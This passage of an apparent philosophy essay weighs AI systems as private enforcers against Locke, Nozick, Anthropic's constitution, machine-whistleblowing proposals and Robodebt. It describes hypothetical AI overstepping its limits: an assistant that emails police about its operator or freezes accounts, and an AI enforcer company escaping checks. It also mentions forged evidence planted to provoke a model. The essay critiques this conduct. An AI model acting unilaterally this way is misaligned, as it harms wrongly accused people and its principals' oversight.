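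*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its models, discusses an assistant that discovers its operator's fraud. It gives four reasons why the assistant shouldn't act alone: it sees only part of the situation, it has few ways to check what it sees, someone may be deceiving it to provoke it into doing harm, and its mistakes may repeat across many conversations. The assistant should usually raise the matter or decline to continue. Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once it has tried everything else. Although the company relies more on judgment than on rules, it wants Claude to rule out such reports for now, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough and society has made no arrangements for them.

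Two other passages are relevant to the frozen accounts. Askell and colleagues hold a model to a higher standard when it acts without instructions, just as a financial adviser is more to blame for putting a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative than on the client's orders. They also say that the absolute prohibitions on Claude restrict what it does without giving it goals to pursue. For example, Claude must never help anyone make a biological weapon, but that rule doesn't direct it to stop other people from making one. Locke, by contrast, thought that everyone bound by the law of nature may also enforce it.

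### Bad motives and bad information

Locke and Anthropic both advise against private enforcement. Locke worries that punishers are badly motivated, by anger in their own cases and laziness in other people's, while Anthropic worries mostly about the limits of what an assistant can know.

Software removes the anger and laziness of human enforcers, but that laziness gives some protection to people who commit small offences, which their neighbours may not bother to punish. A machine could pursue every late repayment and every exaggerated expense claim. Locke assumed that strangers would punish too little, so he offers only proportion and calm reason as protection against a stranger who punishes too much.

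Deception is a bigger danger for the assistant than for Cara. Suppose Ann is honest and a competitor plants forged invoices in her files. Cara could visit the supplier, ask the neighbours and take time to think. The assistant may have nothing but the files, and a competitor who learns how it reacts can use it against her. Locke has no equivalent of this worry, although people can trick a human vigilante too.

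Errors also add up differently. Suppose an assistant checks the books of 10 million firms, one in a thousand of which is committing serious fraud. It does the job very well, catching 95 per cent of the frauds and wrongly accusing only 0.5 per cent of the honest firms.

| | Firms | Accused |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Honest | 9,990,000 | 49,950 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 59,450 |

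About 84 per cent of the firms the AI accuses are honest. If it only reports them, investigators can clear most of them, though this takes time and causes worry. If it freezes their accounts, nearly 50,000 honest firms can't pay their staff. A village full of Caras with the same error rates would accuse the same proportion of honest firms, but they would make different mistakes from one another, and somebody might notice. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. Askell and colleagues similarly suggest that Claude should imagine a thousand different people sending it the same message, because its answer works more like a policy than a single choice.

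Anthropic's reasons depend more on present limits than Locke's do. Developers could give an assistant more context, better ways to check facts and colleagues to consult, but Locke doubted that most people would ever become fair judges in their own cases.

### Whistleblowing through authorised channels

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle. Rules can't foresee everything, so an agent that can never break them will sometimes do harm by obeying. Machines also have access to information that the public doesn't. For example, studies have found that some websites ask visitors for permission to collect data, then collect it even when they refuse. A "valve" in the consent software could alert the company when this happens, then an auditor if nothing changes, and finally the users and the regulator.

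They don't want machines to tell on people whenever they see fit. They reserve the word "whistleblowing" for reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the machine, and such a report deserves protection only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It breaks a duty of secrecy.
2. It goes through a channel authorised for whistleblowing.
3. It concerns the producer and not a user.
4. The machine had privileged access to what it discloses.
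5. It alleges non-trivial wrongdoing.
6. The allegation is coherent, and no highly reliable evidence contradicts it.
7. It goes first to internal compliance, unless the matter is urgent.

If internal compliance fails to act, the report may go to an independent auditor or a regulator. Investigators then check the claim while the system hides the identity of whoever made it. Reports about users raise separate questions of confidentiality. In one example, a smart house calls the police because it detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy for the home in this case.

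By these standards, the assistant's email to the police was probably an unauthorised disclosure. Ann's firm may count as the producer because it deployed the assistant, but nobody had authorised the channel, and the assistant never tried internal compliance. So even this defence of machine whistleblowing doesn't support an assistant that acts entirely on its own. The defence is closer to OpenAI's rule than it first appears, because a model that used a reporting channel on its operator's instructions would be pursuing a goal it had been given.

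The obvious weakness is that, at a small firm, Ann may run internal compliance herself. She could delete the report or decline to install the valve. Slavkovik and colleagues admit that producers have little reason to build these channels, which cost money, reveal embarrassing facts and give hackers a new way in, so a law would probably have to require them. The sixth condition also wouldn't stop the competitor's forged invoices, which may be coherent. That is tolerable as long as the machine only reports what it has seen and someone else investigates.

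### A machine more accurate than any court

Suppose instead that the machine's information is excellent. Of every 1,000 people the second village's court convicts, 40 are innocent. A private company offers an AI system that catches just as many offenders and favours nobody, and only 1 in every 1,000 people it convicts is innocent.

This would be hard to know. If nobody may appeal against the system's verdicts, there will be no exonerations, so it could look perfect however many innocent people it convicted. If the company trained it on old verdicts, it might also score well by repeating the court's mistakes. But suppose the villagers have tested it on cases where the truth came out later, and the figures are right.

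Locke's complaint about partial judges then gives Ann no reason to prefer the court. MacDonald's worry that vigilantes don't know the elements of a crime no longer applies either. Even the case against human vigilantes weakens, since Cara could consult the system before bolting the barn door, and the court would no longer be better than she is at finding out what happened.

Nozick allows people to forbid methods of punishment that are much riskier than their own. If the system's customers are used to 1 wrongful conviction in 1,000, a court with 40 in 1,000 is much riskier, so they could forbid it from trying them. This is an odd result, because Nozick meant the argument to let a dominant association stop Cara. The customers would still owe compensation for the ban, and they would first have to make their evidence public. A company that kept its tests secret would therefore fail Nozick's conditions,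 however accurate its system was.

Other objections still apply to the machine. It can't be accurate about the right length for Ann's sentence, because there is no such fact. It may apply the same scale to everyone, but someone has to pick the scale, and Kant would ask why the company's choice should bind Ann. She and her neighbours can change the court's rules, but she has no say in how the company runs the system. Duff would add that at a trial Ann answers to her fellow citizens, and the machine isn't a citizen.

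These objections don't justify ignoring the machine. Of every 1,000 people the court convicts, 39 would be better off under the machine, and it would be callous to console them with the fact that a public court made the mistake. Accuracy is a strong reason for the court to use the machine, but a much weaker reason to replace the court with it. The village can use the system without giving its maker the power to punish. The court could consult it in every case, set the scale of sentences itself and let judges overrule it for stated reasons.

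### The good prince and his successor

Locke warned that nobody can judge between an absolute ruler and his subjects. This warning applies even if the system is never wrong about robbery. The system may be impartial between Ann and Ben, but some disputes will involve the company itself. The villagers may think its fees are too high or its directors have committed fraud. If the company's own system decides those cases and nobody may overrule it, the villagers are in the same position as Ben when the king took his field.

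The company can also change the machine. In section 166, Locke cites a saying that the reigns of good princes have been "always most dangerous to the liberties of their people". People let a good prince act outside the law because he does so for their benefit, and his successors then claim the same freedom as their right. An accurate machine would win the same kind of trust. By the time the company released a worse version or sold the business, the village might have no judges left who knew how to run a trial.

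An AI enforcer's size would make matters worse. Locke argues in section 137 that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than a person exposed to 100,000 separate men. Separate men may disagree, and some will refuse to do wrong. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that people who wanted to seize power illegitimately used to need willing soldiers and officials, but AI systems could do that work instead. They therefore want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that might refuse, even when Anthropic asks.

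Nozick's dominant association is a reasonable model of how the company might come to power, as customers moved to the most accurate judge and the strongest enforcer. His theory would still let competitors with sound methods protect their members, but that would help little if nobody could afford to build a competing machine. Askell and colleagues suggest judging power by whether it was gained through a fair process, whether anything can check it, and whether it operates openly. A company that won its customers honestly would have gained its power fairly, but there could still be nothing to check it.

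### Whether the state's permission is enough

If the state adopted a private AI enforcer, the enforcer would no longer be a vigilante on most definitions. Alon Harel and Gadi Perl (2024) think a deeper objection would remain. In *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?*, they argue that decisions made by AI algorithms can't count as public decisions, meaning decisions made in the name of the citizens, even when a public institution uses the algorithm.

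The claim seems too strong for a speed camera, because a legislature has set the limit and the fine, and the camera only measures the car's speed. It is more persuasive when the system has to use discretion. If the state buys a model to sentence robbers, the developer's training will fill the gaps in the model's instructions. Dorfman and Harel wanted officials to fill those gaps by deferring to a shared view of the public interest. Relying on the developer is rather like renting Cara's barn and letting her decide what happens when Ann falls ill, except that the developer's choices would affect every prisoner in the country.

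Dorfman and Harel dismissed as fantastic the idea of a contractor's staff who defer to the state in everything, but the idea is less fantastic for software. OpenAI's rule against adopting other goals aims at something similar, and officials could correct a model more quickly than they can correct a thousand prison officers. Harel and Perl could answer that having no purposes is different from taking part in public reasoning, since a thermostat has no purposes either. That answer is right about thermostats, but less obviously right about a system that can explain its decisions and change them when an elected minister objects.

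A perfectly deferential system is also dangerous. *Law-Following AI* warns that a government staffed by "AI henchmen", which obey their superiors and break the law whenever it is useful, would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people. The article proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse illegal orders, and that a government should have to show that an agent follows the law before using it. Such an agent would refuse to break the law itself but wouldn't go looking for others who break it.

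Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a state's permission can be worth little. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated process to recover welfare payments it believed people had received by mistake. The software was much simpler than modern AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

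Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her total earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 over 26 fortnights. Say benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The system applies the A$500 average to the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing and calculates that she was overpaid by A$200 in each. She receives a demand for A$2,600, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

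People who got these demands had to prove them wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and reported that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the averaging would be unlawful without new legislation.

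Most of Robodebt was an attempt at reparation, not punishment, because the state was asking for its own money back. It became more like punishment when the government added a 10 per cent recovery fee to some of the debts. In the student's case, the fee would be A$260 for an offence she hadn't committed. A more capable system might have detected that she was out of work for half the year, but accuracy alone wouldn't have given the government the legal power it lacked.

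Locke says in section 202 that an official who goes beyond the power the law gives him "ceases in that to be a magistrate", and that people may oppose him like anyone else who uses force against their rights. By that standard, the department had no more authority to collect the student's A$2,600 than a neighbour would have had, though it was part of the state and so hardly anyone would call it a vigilante. Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued, was able to challenge her debt in the Federal Court in 2019 because the department didn't control the court, and the government conceded that the debt was invalid.
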